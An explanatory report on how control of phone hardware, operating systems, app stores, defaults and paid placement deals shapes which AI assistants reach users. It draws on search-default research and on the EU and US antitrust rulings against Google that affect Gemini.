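# How control of devices, operating systems, app stores and defaults shapes deployed AI

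## How an AI system reaches a user and who controls each step

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a general-purpose service that answers requests and may also act in other apps for the user. On a phone, an assistant depends on its developer and on whoever makes the phone, writes its operating system, runs its app store and chooses its defaults, the services the phone uses unless the user changes a setting. A company that controls one or more of these steps is a distributor. Google develops Gemini and is also a distributor, because it owns the Android operating system and the Play store. Apple owns the iPhone, the iOS operating system, the App Store and its own assistant, Siri.

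Control over these routes predates AI assistants, and American and European authorities spent more than a decade examining how Google used it in web search. An assistant that runs errands needs much more from a phone than the text box a search engine needs. It has to hear its user, read what is on the screen and operate other companies' apps.

### From a wake word to a dinner order

A person in the United States might say "Hey Google, order my usual dinner" to a Samsung Galaxy S26. Gemini has handled requests like this since March 2026, when Google released a test version that could reorder a customer's last meal from the delivery service DoorDash, according to Perishable News' *Google Gemini and DoorDash Partner to Order Food on Pixel 10* (2026).

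Even when the phone's screen is off, a dedicated chip called the digital signal processor constantly compares incoming sound with a stored model of the wake word. Samsung and its suppliers provide the chip and its firmware, the low-level software that runs it. But apps reach the chip through Android, so these companies do not alone decide who may use it. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reports that outside developers have had no access to this hardware path. A user who prefers ChatGPT therefore has to start it by hand.

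Android then launches an assistant. Saying "Hey Google" opens Google's own, while a long press on the power button opens the default assistant. Only one app can be the default at a time. Samsung chooses it before selling the phone, and the user can change it later. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, which explains a July 2026 decision about Android, notes that phone makers remain free to choose the default apps and earn money from that placement.

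Gemini comes with the phone, but users usually have to install DoorDash and most rival assistants from an app store. The store's owner reviews apps, ranks them in search results and can remove them. This step is easy to overlook because the user may have installed DoorDash months before placing the dinner order.

To interpret "usual", the assistant has to find out what the user normally eats. One app can access another only if the operating system provides a way and the user agrees. Google designs the permissions and consent screens. For food orders, Gemini uses screen automation, in which software operates another app as a person would. The phone opens DoorDash in a virtual window, which Google says keeps Gemini away from the rest of the device.

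The model that chooses what to tap runs in the cloud, not on the phone. 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders* reports that that virtual screen is processed there. Google trains the model, writes its system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's request) and decides which customers get which version.

DoorDash controls the menu, the price and the customer's account. If a dish has sold out, Gemini asks the user what to do. Once the basket is ready, a notification sends the user to DoorDash's app to complete the order. Google chooses which apps take part. Android Central's *Gemini on the Pixel 10 can now handle tasks* named six early ones, including Uber, Grubhub and Starbucks, and by August 2026 there were more than 40, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reports Gemini App Is Its Fastest Product to 1 Billion Users*. Google also limits who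 can use the feature. In mid-2026, users had to be adults in the United States or Korea with a personal Google account and one of a few recent Pixel or Samsung phones, according to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*.

If the same person made the same request to ChatGPT on the same phone, ChatGPT could suggest a dinner. To order it, OpenAI would need another route, such as a direct connection to DoorDash's servers, and a separate arrangement with every other company whose app a user might want to operate. The Commission lists almost the same example, a food order with the prompt "as usual", among the experiences that Android has reserved for Gemini. The July decision requires Google to open screen automation and ten other Android features to rivals in the EU, nearly all of it by 1 August 2027.

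### What makes a step a chokepoint

A step between an AI system and its users is a chokepoint when it meets three conditions: few companies control it, avoiding it requires developers or users to spend a lot of money or effort or lose functions, and the controller can in practice refuse access or change its terms. Without that last condition, even a monopoly gives little power over AI. For example, a firm that supplied the microphone in every phone would be very hard to avoid, but it could not favour one assistant over another because a microphone passes the same signal to every app.

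The layers of the dinner order do very differently on this test.

| Layer | Who controls it here | Few controllers? | Costly to avoid? | Means of refusal or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and firmware | Samsung and its suppliers; Google governs apps' access | Yes | Yes for a wake word; a button is the alternative | Keep outside wake words off the chip |
| Operating system | Google | Yes | Yes: the user needs another phone | Withhold a feature from outside apps |
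| Default setting | Samsung at sale, the user afterwards | Yes | Open to dispute: a change takes a few taps | Give the place to another assistant |
| App store | Google, through Play | Yes | Varies by phone and country | Reject, remove or demote an app |
| Permissions | Google designs them, the user grants them | Yes | Yes, for tasks in other apps | Deny access or add warnings |
| Model | Google | No: several developers compete | Low, if the phone treats rivals equally | Change the model or its instructions |
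| Outside app | DoorDash | No: Uber Eats and Grubhub compete | Moderate | Close accounts or limit automated use |

Most public argument about AI concerns the model, but the model does not count as a chokepoint here, because a dissatisfied user can turn to another developer. This holds only if the phone lets the other developer's assistant do the same job. The default setting is the hardest layer to classify. Changing it takes almost no effort, so whether it is a chokepoint depends on how many people ever change it, and the long record of search engine defaults is the best evidence on that.

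### Why one phone per person gives its operating system's owner power

The operating system clearly passes the test because of single-homing, which means using only one device or service of a kind. Scott Morton points out that people generally carry one phone and will use only an assistant that works on it. An assistant's developer must therefore go through the company that controls that phone's operating system.

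Competition between Apple and Google does not remove this power, even if they compete hard for every buyer and phones get better and cheaper as a result. Once somebody has bought an Android phone, a developer whom Google turns away has no other route into that phone and cannot win the user back by improving its iPhone app. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck, in which companies compete for users but each has a monopoly over access to the users it wins. The threat that customers will change phones to get the assistant they want could discipline Google, but that threat is probably weak as long as they have never seen the rival assistant work with full access.

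Single-homing applies to the phone, not the assistant. Many people could keep ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on one device, or open any of them in a laptop browser, so the phone's operating system hardly matters for a question about history. It does matter for ordering dinner, because the assistant needs access to the microphone, the screen and other apps. Allowing only one app to be the default assistant also brings back single-homing within the phone. Scott Morton therefore considers it important to let several wake words run at once, so that a person could call different assistants for different tasks.

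Android's and iOS's market shares depend on the measure used. In the EU, the Commission estimates that around 60% of mobile users are on Google Android. It gives no figure for iOS, but since almost all European phones run one of the two systems, Apple's share must be close to the remaining 40%. Worldwide, Android accounted for 68.5% of mobile web traffic from January to September 2026 and iOS for 31.3%, according to data from the web-measurement firm StatCounter cited by MobiLoud. GSMA Intelligence's *Platforms in play* counts active connections instead, and puts Android at about 80% and iOS at about 17%. In the second quarter of 2026, Android had 73% of new phone sales, iOS 20% and Huawei's HarmonyOS 5%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported by NoypiGeeks. iPhone owners appear to browse more per person than Android owners, so traffic is the better guide to how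 much each system is used, and connections are the better guide to the number of phones.

Market shares vary far more between countries than between these measures. Counterpoint Research puts iOS at 51% of American sales and 9% of Indian sales in the second quarter of 2026. In China, Android took 58%, HarmonyOS 24% and iOS 18%. Chinese manufacturers also sell Android phones without Google's store and apps, so Android's worldwide share overstates how many people Google can reach or refuse to serve.

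### Reach and behaviour

Control over these layers affects both reach, meaning which AI systems people use, and behaviour, meaning what those systems say and do when used. In the dinner order, reach is whether Gemini or ChatGPT answers, while behaviour includes whether the assistant opens DoorDash or Uber Eats, whether it asks before spending money, and whether it would add a bottle of wine for a seventeen-year-old.

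A company can change who uses an AI system or what the system can do without changing the other. In October 2026, Google limited free Gemini accounts to its Flash-Lite model (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The same people could still open the same app, but the selection of models answering them had changed. Often, however, one effect leads to the other. If an operating system withholds screen automation from ChatGPT, ChatGPT can do less, and people who want it to run errands have a reason to leave. The number of users may also affect what a system can do. Scott Morton argues that a company with more users can improve its models by learning from their interactions, while a rival shut out of phones loses that material.

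The available user numbers measure reach in different ways. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports weekly users for ChatGPT, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports monthly users for Gemini, which counts anyone who visits once in a month. The number for Claude is an outside estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported in International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). The market shares come from 林 (2026), in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, a Taiwanese news report that uses data from Sensor Tower for apps and from Similarweb, another analytics firm, for websites.

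| Assistant | Users | Share of assistant-app market, May 2026 | Share of web traffic to AI services, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week (September 2026) | 46.4% | 55.7% |
| Gemini | More than 1 billion a month (October 2026) | 27.7% | 24.2% |
| Claude | About 245 million a month (May 2026) | 10.3% | 11.5% |

All of these figures have limitations. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that people with several accounts or devices can appear more than once in OpenAI's count. The one billion figure for Gemini excludes Gmail's Gemini features and AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, which has more than a billion monthly users of its own. Similarweb's web figures exclude phone apps, where Google's position is strongest.

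ChatGPT has the largest audience even though OpenAI owns neither of the two big phone operating systems, so an assistant can reach a billion people without its developer controlling the phone. Control still seems to help, however. 9to5Google (2026) reports that just over 100 million of Gemini's billion users are on iOS, roughly a tenth, which is well below the iPhone's share of phones on any of the worldwide measures above. In American web traffic, where control of the phone matters least, Claude had 14.8% in October against Gemini's 16.5%, a much narrower gap than the one between their apps worldwide. Neither comparison isolates the effect of distribution, because iPhone owners differ from Android owners in country and income, Gemini's total includes people on computers, and Claude may appeal more to people who work at a desk.

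### Three kinds of law

An antitrust judgment is a court ruling that a company has broken competition law. It usually comes years after the conduct and can include orders to change how the company does business. The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law, sets fixed duties in advance for gatekeepers, the large platforms that the EU has designated under it. One duty is to give rival services free access to the operating-system features that the gatekeeper's own services use. Safety and content rules limit what an AI service may produce or whom it may serve, and a government can impose them on an app store or a phone maker as well as on the model's developer.

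Antitrust law and the Digital Markets Act deal mainly with which AI systems can reach users, while safety and content rules deal mainly with how those systems behave. The July decision on Android covers both. It opens screen automation to assistants that compete with Google's Gemini, but because the feature gives software so much control over a phone, it also allows Google to admit only services that meet set standards of privacy, security and integrity. Google and independent certifiers will apply those standards, and so will decide which competitors can use the feature.

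## What search engine defaults show about users' choices

Google paid other companies more than $26 billion in 2021 to make Google Search the default search engine in their products, even though users can switch to another in a few taps or clicks. Courts and economists have spent years working out why a setting that is so easy to change is worth so much. Their answers are also relevant to whether the default assistant on a phone will matter in the same way.

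### Four ways a default can hold users

A switching cost is the time and effort it takes to find the right menu and change the setting. Inattention means that a user never considers switching, and so keeps the default even if changing it would take no effort and be worthwhile. Other users consider switching but have mistaken beliefs about the alternatives, for example that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gives much worse results than it does. Lack of experience allows these beliefs to persist, because people who never use Bing don't find out that they were wrong, and it also prevents them from getting used to Bing.

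A large market share is not evidence of any of these. *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (Vasquez Duque, 2025) compares how often people end up with an option when it is the default with how often they would pick it if they had to choose. If the two rates match, the default has no effect, even if nobody changes it.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, put all four mechanisms into one equation. In a browser that starts with Google, Bing's share of users is:

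Bing's share = (1 − φ) × S(Δ − c)

Here φ is the fraction of users who never pay attention to the choice, and c is the switching cost. Δ is how much better people think Bing is than Google, which is negative for most of them. Because tastes differ, some people will choose Bing even if most think it worse, and S is the fraction of attentive users who do so at a given value of Δ − c. Using Bing can change Δ, because people then judge Bing by what they found rather than what they imagined.

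Even a small switching cost could shift many users to the default if search engines improve with use. Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, models a default that diverts a few users from a rival. The rival then has less data, so its results get worse and more users leave. In this model the default shifts demand by σ/(2(t − η)), where σ is the switching cost, t is the strength of users' personal preferences and η is the rate at which quality rises with the number of users. As η approaches t, the denominator approaches zero, so a trivial switching cost can move a large part of the market. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much extra users improve search results, which Allcott and colleagues also estimated.

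### What the court found in 2024

On 5 August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search. The case centred on contracts in which Google paid phone makers such as Apple and Samsung, and browser developers such as Mozilla, to make Google Search their default. Hovenkamp reports that Apple alone received about $20 billion a year, and that people make 70–80% of all searches in browsers or apps where Google is the default. Some of those searches are made in Google's own browser, Chrome.

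The evidence before the court included slides, published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), in which an expert concluded that search defaults create a "sizable and robust bias towards the default" and that the effect is stronger on mobile devices than on personal computers. The ruling also cited Google's internal experiments, which suggested that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. That is striking evidence of market power, but it doesn't distinguish between the four mechanisms. People who think every other search engine is worse would stay if quality declined, and so would people who never think about which one they use.

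An older comparison comes from the American government's case against Microsoft in the late 1990s. Chen and Schwartz (2025), in *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*, recall that the share of Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, rose from 20% to 90% at internet providers that distributed it as the default, and from 20% to 30% at other providers. This gap probably overstates the effect of defaults today, because downloading a second browser over a slow connection was a nuisance then.

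Google argued that people use its search engine because it is better, and that competition is "only a click away". The size of its payments for default placement does not refute this, because a high bid shows that the default is valuable to the bidder but not why users stay. In Chen and Schwartz's model, two firms bid for a default and the better product usually wins. But the winner then shows more advertising or collects more data than it otherwise would, because users who find it hard to switch will put up with it. Those users can end up worse off than if the weaker firm had won.

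In 2025 the court let the payments continue under one-year contracts, and the dispute is now before an appeals court. DuckDuckGo (2026), a smaller search engine with an interest in the outcome, argued there in August that Google's defaults distort consumer demand.

### Paying people to leave Google

Separating the mechanisms requires changing people's defaults and observing what they do. Allcott and colleagues did this in spring 2024 with 2,354 American adults who used Chrome or Microsoft's Edge browser on a desktop or laptop. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who had a clear main search engine and kept the extension to the end. About 96% of them were Google users, and the researchers randomly divided these users into groups.

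| Group of Google users | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches late in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Control (52 people) | Explained how to change bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active choice (149) | Asked which search engine each person wanted as the default and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Default change (136) | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then gave no further instructions | 40% |
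| Paid trial (1,059) | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then made each person choose | 22%, among people who saw Bing's normal results |

Google users in the active-choice group had to consider which search engine they wanted and had help with the settings, and only 1.2% moved to Bing. Neither inattention nor the effort of switching could have kept the others on Google, so they wanted it, or at least thought they did.

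In the default-change group, 81% of those offered the $10 accepted. Those who accepted were free to go back to Google after two days, but 66% of them were still using Bing after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

Out of every 100 Google users, about 1 moves to Bing when made to choose. When offered $10 to change their default to Bing, 81 accept, and 46% of those, or about 37, stay. That estimate looks about right, because Bing's share of searches across the whole group, including people who turned the money down, settled at 40%. However, the group was small, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10.

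The gap between 1 and 37 helps to explain Google's payments. Google stood to lose few users if people were asked to choose a search engine, but many if Apple or Samsung made Bing the default. The gap also suggests that a default is a chokepoint mainly for rival companies. A user can change the default with almost no effort, but a rival can't easily get around it, because millions of people who would keep using the rival's product if it came with their device will neither look for it nor pick it from a list.

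#### Why they stayed

Two months later, the researchers asked some of the people who had kept Bing why they had done so. In the default-change group, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing.

The paid trial helps to separate these motives because it required participants to choose a search engine again at the end. Of those who had switched to Bing for $10, 33% kept it. Bing's final share of searches was 22% in the paid-trial group and 2.5% in the active-choice group, and the main difference between the groups was two weeks of experience with Bing. Its share was 40% in the default-change group, which did not have to choose again. Experience therefore explains roughly the increase from 2.5% to 22%, and inattention explains much of the increase from 22% to 40%. The split is inexact because more people accepted the default-change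 group's two-day offer than the paid trial's two-week offer.

Of the users who stayed with Bing after the paid trial, 66% said they did so because it was better than they had expected, and 57% because they had got used to it. They could give both reasons. On a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better), their average rating of overall quality began at −1.43 and rose by 0.53 after the trial.

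The researchers also secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page of Bing for some participants, so that the least relevant came first. After two weeks, these Google users rated the relevance of Bing's links only slightly below what they had expected before trying it. Yet the reversal had no statistically significant effect on the share of people who kept using Bing. The best estimate is a fall of 3.4 percentage points, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

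Many participants had only a weak preference between Google and Bing. An offer of $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share to 31%, and $10 raised it to 64%. But $25 raised it only to 74%, so a substantial minority strongly preferred Google.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate the size of each mechanism. They estimated switching costs at less than half a cent per two weeks, which is effectively zero. They also estimated that about 34% of users, with a plausible range of 20% to 41%, are persistently inattentive, meaning that they would never reconsider their default. Users' own accounts don't fully match the model, since some said that switching back was too much effort. But if effort were the only thing keeping people from switching, far more than 1.2% should have switched when the researchers walked them through the settings.

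### What different remedies would do

Allcott and colleagues then used their model to simulate changes to the whole American desktop market, treating it as a contest between Google and Bing. One change was a choice screen, which makes users pick a search engine instead of receiving a default. They measured the effect on users as consumer surplus, the dollar value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

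| Simulated change | Google's market share | Consumer surplus per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | No change |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| No inattention, switching costs or mistaken beliefs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

The equation for Bing's share shows why a Bing default has such a large effect. Of 100 Chrome users whose browser now starts with Bing, 34 never pay attention and stay with it. The other 66 learn what Bing is like, and about 18% of them, or 12 people, prefer it, which brings the total to 46 Bing users. If the same 100 people had correct beliefs about Bing but still started with Google, only those 12 would use Bing.

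A Bing default does so much harm in the simulation because most of the 34 inattentive people would have preferred Google, some of them strongly. The exact loss is uncertain because it depends on an assumed limit on how much anyone values Google over Bing. Raising that limit from $25 to $50 per two weeks increases the annual loss from about $73 to about $110 per user.

A delayed choice screen avoids most of this harm because people try Bing for two weeks before they have to choose a search engine. It cuts Google's share by about 15 percentage points and leaves users about as well off as before. The researchers concede that it would be challenging to implement. A regulator would have to give millions of people a search engine that most of them do not want. The calculation also assumes that people go through this once every six years, when they replace their computers.

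Users' welfare can also improve with little change in market share. In another simulation, users of both Chrome and Edge had to choose a search engine. Google's share rose by only 0.2 percentage points, but consumer surplus rose by $5.47, mainly because inattentive Edge users who preferred Google no longer had Bing by default. This result would satisfy a regulator who wants people to have the product they prefer, but not one who wants to weaken Google.

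The same study suggests that Hovenkamp's feedback loop is weak in search. Using Bing's records, the researchers estimated that access to all of Google's data would raise the rate at which people click Bing's top result from 23.5% to 24.8%, with almost no effect on market shares. They call these estimates more speculative than the rest of their work because they rely on new queries and strong assumptions. Microsoft supplied the records, three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft Research, and another has consulted for Google on litigation.

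### Choice screens in Europe, Russia and Turkey

Governments have tried some of these remedies on real phones. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) compared Google's market share before and after three interventions with its share in countries that did not intervene. Google lost less than 1 percentage point in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and more than 10 points in both Russia and Turkey.

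The European Commission ruled against Google in 2018, and the remedy was a choice screen on Android. Decarolis and colleagues describe the first version, from April 2019, in which users who opened Google's app store after an update saw a list of extra search engines and browsers. They could add as many as they liked to the apps already on the phone. Google later auctioned places on the screen to search engines, then dropped the auction and let them appear for free.

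Russia also used a choice screen, but Vasquez Duque warns against treating the Russian result as a test of choice screens in general. Google also had to end its exclusive agreements with phone makers and let them preinstall other search engines. The screen offered only two alternatives to Google, Mail.ru and Yandex, and Yandex was already a strong national company. Turkey barred Google from requiring or paying for exclusive default placement but did not use a choice screen. Huawei, which sold many phones there, made Yandex its default.

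These results fit the experiment well. Very few people switched search engines when asked to choose, but many did when phone makers changed what they installed. Yandex was already a well-known competitor in both Russia and Turkey, though, so a less familiar search engine might not have gained as much.

The EU extended choice screens in March 2024, when the main duties of the Digital Markets Act took effect. Vasquez Duque estimates that Google's share of mobile search in the EU then fell by 0.56 percentage points, from above 95%, and Chrome's share of browsing by 1.8 points. The estimates compare EU countries with other rich countries up to early 2025. Vasquez Duque takes these small changes as evidence that people like Google and are less inert than regulators suppose. In the paid trial, people did prefer Google when asked, but a good number changed their minds after using another search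 engine, and a choice screen alone does not give people that experience.

The figures for Firefox, Mozilla's browser, look much more impressive. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) compared daily use in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 others. From the fifteenth month after the rule took effect, Firefox had 113% more daily users on EU iPhones and iPads than it would have had without the rule, and 12% more on Android.

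Part of the difference between the two systems comes from who saw the screen. Apple showed it to existing users when they opened Safari. On Android it appeared mainly on new or reset devices, so most people with an older phone never saw it. Akesson and colleagues estimate very roughly that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who did see it.

Design may have mattered too. Apple's first version had a "Not Now" button. A later version removed it, made users look through the whole list and put a newly downloaded browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen. The estimated effect on Apple devices rose from about 64% in the eleventh month to 98% in the thirteenth, soon after this redesign, but the study does not isolate the redesign's contribution.

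Firefox use could have doubled with only a tiny change in the market, because Firefox started with so few users. It averaged about 870,000 daily users on Apple devices across the EU between 2022 and 2025. Vasquez Duque estimates that Firefox gained less than half a percentage point of market share, though those data end before the period in which Akesson and colleagues found the largest effect. Firefox data cannot show which browsers lost users. Two of the Akesson study's seven authors work for Mozilla.

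Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* presents the same findings as proof that people use a real choice when they are given one. It adds that people have chosen Firefox on these screens more than six million times, and that those who do are much more likely to keep it. Radic (2026), in *If at First Consumers Don’t Switch, Regulate Again*, objects that supporters of the Act respect consumers' choices only when they like the result. For example, fewer than 1% of Meta's users chose its paid, ad-free subscription, and few of the Act's supporters treated that as the public's decision. The objection is partly fair. Six million selections show that some people wanted another browser and hadn't got round to installing one, but they don't show that the browser market has become much more competitive.

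### How far this applies to AI assistants

None of these studies changed anyone's default AI assistant. Allcott and colleagues studied only desktop computers, because parts of their experiment could not run on phones, and they compared two products that do nearly the same job. Expert evidence in the Google case suggests that defaults have a stronger effect on phones. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that should test this for search by changing the default search engine directly on people's iPhones. One version leaves Google off the list of choices. The researchers had begun collecting data but had not yet reported results.

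European rules have not produced a test for assistants either. The Digital Markets Act can require choice screens for virtual assistants, as it can for browsers and search engines, but only once the EU has designated the specific service. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) lists operating systems, browsers and Google Search as the services this duty covered in April 2026, and no assistants. The Commission says it is watching how AI chatbots change the way people search.

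ChatGPT is the most obvious evidence against a simple comparison with search. It drew the largest audience of any assistant although its developer did not control a phone, and inattention did not stop users from finding it. But ChatGPT could do things that the assistants already on people's phones could not, so its early growth is weak evidence about what happens when the default assistant is nearly as good.

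The most popular AI assistant is often not the default, whereas in search the default was the product people already knew, which kept them from learning about rivals. ChatGPT users whose phones open Gemini by default regularly experience a competitor, much as the $10 payments gave Google users experience of Bing. If assistants work like search engines, defaults could help Gemini gradually catch up with ChatGPT as people try it and change their minds.

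The Bing experiment gives slight evidence that experience with AI features may affect what users think of them. Participants in the paid trial rated how well each search engine had integrated AI chat. After two weeks with Bing, Google users' ratings moved towards Bing by 0.64 points on this question, compared with 0.28 points on the relevance of its links. The result comes from 156 people rating one search engine feature in 2024, and it measures their opinions, not their use of AI.

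Switching costs will probably be higher for assistants than for search engines. A search engine keeps little that its user would miss, which may be why Allcott and colleagues found a switching cost close to zero. An assistant that stores months of conversations and has access to someone's calendar and shopping accounts is harder to leave. But people may find it easier to use several assistants than several search engines. Only 6.6% of participants made more than a tenth of their searches outside their default search engine, while someone could easily write with Claude at a desk and set a kitchen timer with Gemini. The default would then determine which assistant gets the quick spoken requests, and might have little influence on the rest.

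The biggest difference between search engines and assistants is that an assistant may work less well when it isn't the default, whereas Bing worked just as well either way. An Android user who pays close attention, knows every rival well and faces no switching cost might still keep Gemini because Google doesn't let any other assistant operate apps on the screen. A choice screen wouldn't help that person unless the other assistants could do the same.

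## Paid placement and built-in assistants after the Google search judgment

In a placement deal, an AI developer pays a phone maker, mobile carrier or browser company to preinstall the developer's assistant, display it prominently or make it the default. The court that ruled against Google's search deals in 2024 has since limited the placement deals Google can make for Gemini, but it still allows Google to pay for placement.

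### What the money buys

The payment may be a fixed sum, a share of the product's revenue, or something other than cash. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment*, which Judge Mehta signed on 5 December 2025, also counts marketing help, technical support, better licence terms and certification of a partner's hardware as payment. In return, the partner gives the developer one or more access points, which are places where a user can enter a request, such as a phone's home-screen search box, browser address bar or assistant.

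Companies can buy and sell these positions individually. PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* describes a six-month American search deal that Google and Samsung signed in April 2025, days before the court began its hearing on remedies. Google paid separately for each access point on each device, including phones that people already owned, and Samsung chose which access points to give to Google Search.

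Peter Fitzgerald, a Google vice president, testified at that hearing that the company had also been paying Samsung since January 2025 to preinstall Gemini on its phones. The contract was to run for at least two years and combined fixed monthly payments with a share of the app's revenue.

Dmitry Shevelenko, an executive at Perplexity, a smaller competitor in AI search, testified that Motorola could preinstall Perplexity's app but could not make it the default assistant on new phones because of Motorola's contract with Google. Perplexity had an obvious interest in the outcome, but its account shows why preinstallation and default status are separate advantages.

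### How a deal shuts out rivals

Google could exclude rivals by tying, which means supplying one product only to partners that also take another. The result is much the same as when a phone maker promises not to carry rivals' products. An Android phone without the Play store is hard to sell in the United States, so phone makers will accept a lot of other Google software to get it. Google's licences bundled Search and Chrome with popular apps such as YouTube and Maps. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that accompanied the judgment, Mehta recalled that these agreements had been exclusive in practice. Separate revenue-sharing contracts with phone makers and carriers made the exclusivity formal.

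Linked payments can also keep rivals out. Suppose a company sells 10 million phones and Google pays $5 for each one that has Gemini as its default, but only if all of them do. A rival that wants to be the default on 1 million phones would have to offer more than $50 million, or $50 a phone, because the phone maker would lose Google's entire payment. If Google had to pay for each phone separately, the rival could win those 1 million phones for just over $5 each. A rival that wanted all 10 million would need to pay just over $5 a phone under either arrangement, so separate payments mainly help companies that want to start with a small number of phones.

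Long contracts made Google's paid placements harder to undo. The court found no meaningful competitive rebidding for Google's search deals, and most partners renewed without seriously considering another provider. The Department of Justice (2025) describes the result as a self-reinforcing cycle in which Google used monopoly profits to buy preferential treatment, which then protected those profits.

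### Why a search case covers AI

No witness at the original 2023 trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing made it central to the case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2 September 2025) set out the remedies in principle. In it, Judge Mehta wrote that the proceedings had become as much about keeping Google's dominance from spreading to AI as about search itself.

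Google objected that nobody had proved that it had a monopoly in AI or that it had used Gemini to break the law. Mehta answered that a court may forbid conduct of the same type as the original violation, and that chatbots and search engines overlap because people use both to find information. He relied on the Microsoft case, in which the remedies covered newer technologies that the original violation had not involved.

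This reasoning also limits the term "GenAI Product". The judgment applies it to any software or service that uses generative AI and has among its main functions "answering information-seeking prompts across a wide variety of topics" from a broad range of public information. The Justice Department and the states had proposed covering any product that used generative AI, which would have included features in Gmail and Google Photos. Google had proposed narrower terms, which Mehta thought might leave out future products.

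The judgment names the Gemini app as an example, so the app would still be covered if Google added tasks such as ordering food. But a separate Google product that only operated other apps, and did not answer general questions, might fall outside the definition. The court chose the wording to protect competition in finding information, while an assistant's value may increasingly come from other tasks.

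### The clauses that cover Gemini

Part III of the judgment contains the rules on distribution. Several clauses repeat the same prohibition for Search, Chrome, the older Google Assistant and generative AI products. The table gives the versions that matter for Gemini.

| Clause | What Google may not do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| III.D | License Play or any other Google app only to partners that carry Gemini | Offer Gemini separately, with payment |
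| III.G | Pay partners, or license apps to them, on condition that they refuse rival AI products | Outbid a rival for a particular position |
| III.J | Make payment for Gemini on one device depend on another placement, on that device or any other | Pay for Gemini on every device, one by one |
| III.K | Sign a placement deal that lasts more than a year | Sign a new deal every year |
| III.L | Pay a browser company for one default on condition that it grants another | Pay for each default separately |
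| III.M | Do the same with Apple's own features, including Safari, Siri and the Spotlight search tool | Pay Apple for each default separately |

The phrase "any other Google application" in clause III.D is important because it covers Maps and YouTube. Google had agreed not to use Play, Search or Chrome as leverage for Gemini, but it still wanted to be able to license Maps or YouTube only to phone makers that distributed Gemini exclusively. It argued that Maps, YouTube and Gemini were not monopoly products. Mehta called the proposal self-defeating. Few phone makers would want to sell an Android phone without Maps and YouTube, so an exception for those two apps could have undone much of the rule.

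Google also wanted the ban to cover only written agreements that contained a forbidden condition. The enforcers pointed out that Google could then refuse to license Play to a phone maker that wouldn't take Search, and no such agreement would exist. The court therefore ordered that Google "shall not condition" its licences or payments, whether or not anyone writes the condition down.

The one-year limit on contracts in clause III.K settled another dispute. Google had proposed longer contracts that partners could leave each year without a fee. The enforcers replied that Google could still discourage partners from leaving, for example by raising its payments every year. With a fixed end date, rivals know when to bid. The limit also rules out a contract as long as the one Fitzgerald described for Gemini on Samsung phones.

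Apple has its own clause in the judgment because Google pays it for placement in Apple's own software, whereas Android phone makers license a bundle of Google apps. Under the older search contract, Apple could not choose a different default search engine for Safari's private browsing mode, or one for iPhones and another for Macs. Google may no longer impose such conditions, and its contracts must expressly allow Apple to promote other search engines and AI products.

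Clause III.M clearly applies if Google pays Apple to make Gemini the default AI product in Siri. It is less clear how far the clause applies when Google supplies a model that Apple presents as its own assistant, as in the two companies' agreement on Siri. In that case, the user may see no Google product, and Apple may pay Google.

The judgment defines a device as a single phone, tablet or computer, so even two Galaxy S25s count separately. In theory, Samsung could set Gemini as the default on one and ChatGPT on the next without losing Google's payment for the first. Samsung probably wouldn't divide identical phones this way, but it could make a rival's assistant the default on one model, one carrier's phones or a trial batch.

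#### Duration, data and enforcement

The judgment took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts for six years. Google had asked for three years and the enforcers for up to ten. The judgment covers devices sold in the United States, except those that run ChromeOS, Google's laptop operating system. For four years after it expires, the enforcers can ask the court to require at least four more years of compliance if they have evidence that Google violated the judgment before it expired.

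AI developers may also benefit from the judgment's sections on data. Google must let qualified competitors buy, at marginal cost, parts of its web index and some data on how people use its search engine. It must also supply them with search results for five years. In the first year, a competitor can use these results for no more than 40% of its American queries, and the limit then falls. To qualify, a competitor must meet data security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete in, or with, the markets for search or search advertising. Mehta named OpenAI among the companies that should have no trouble requalifying each year.

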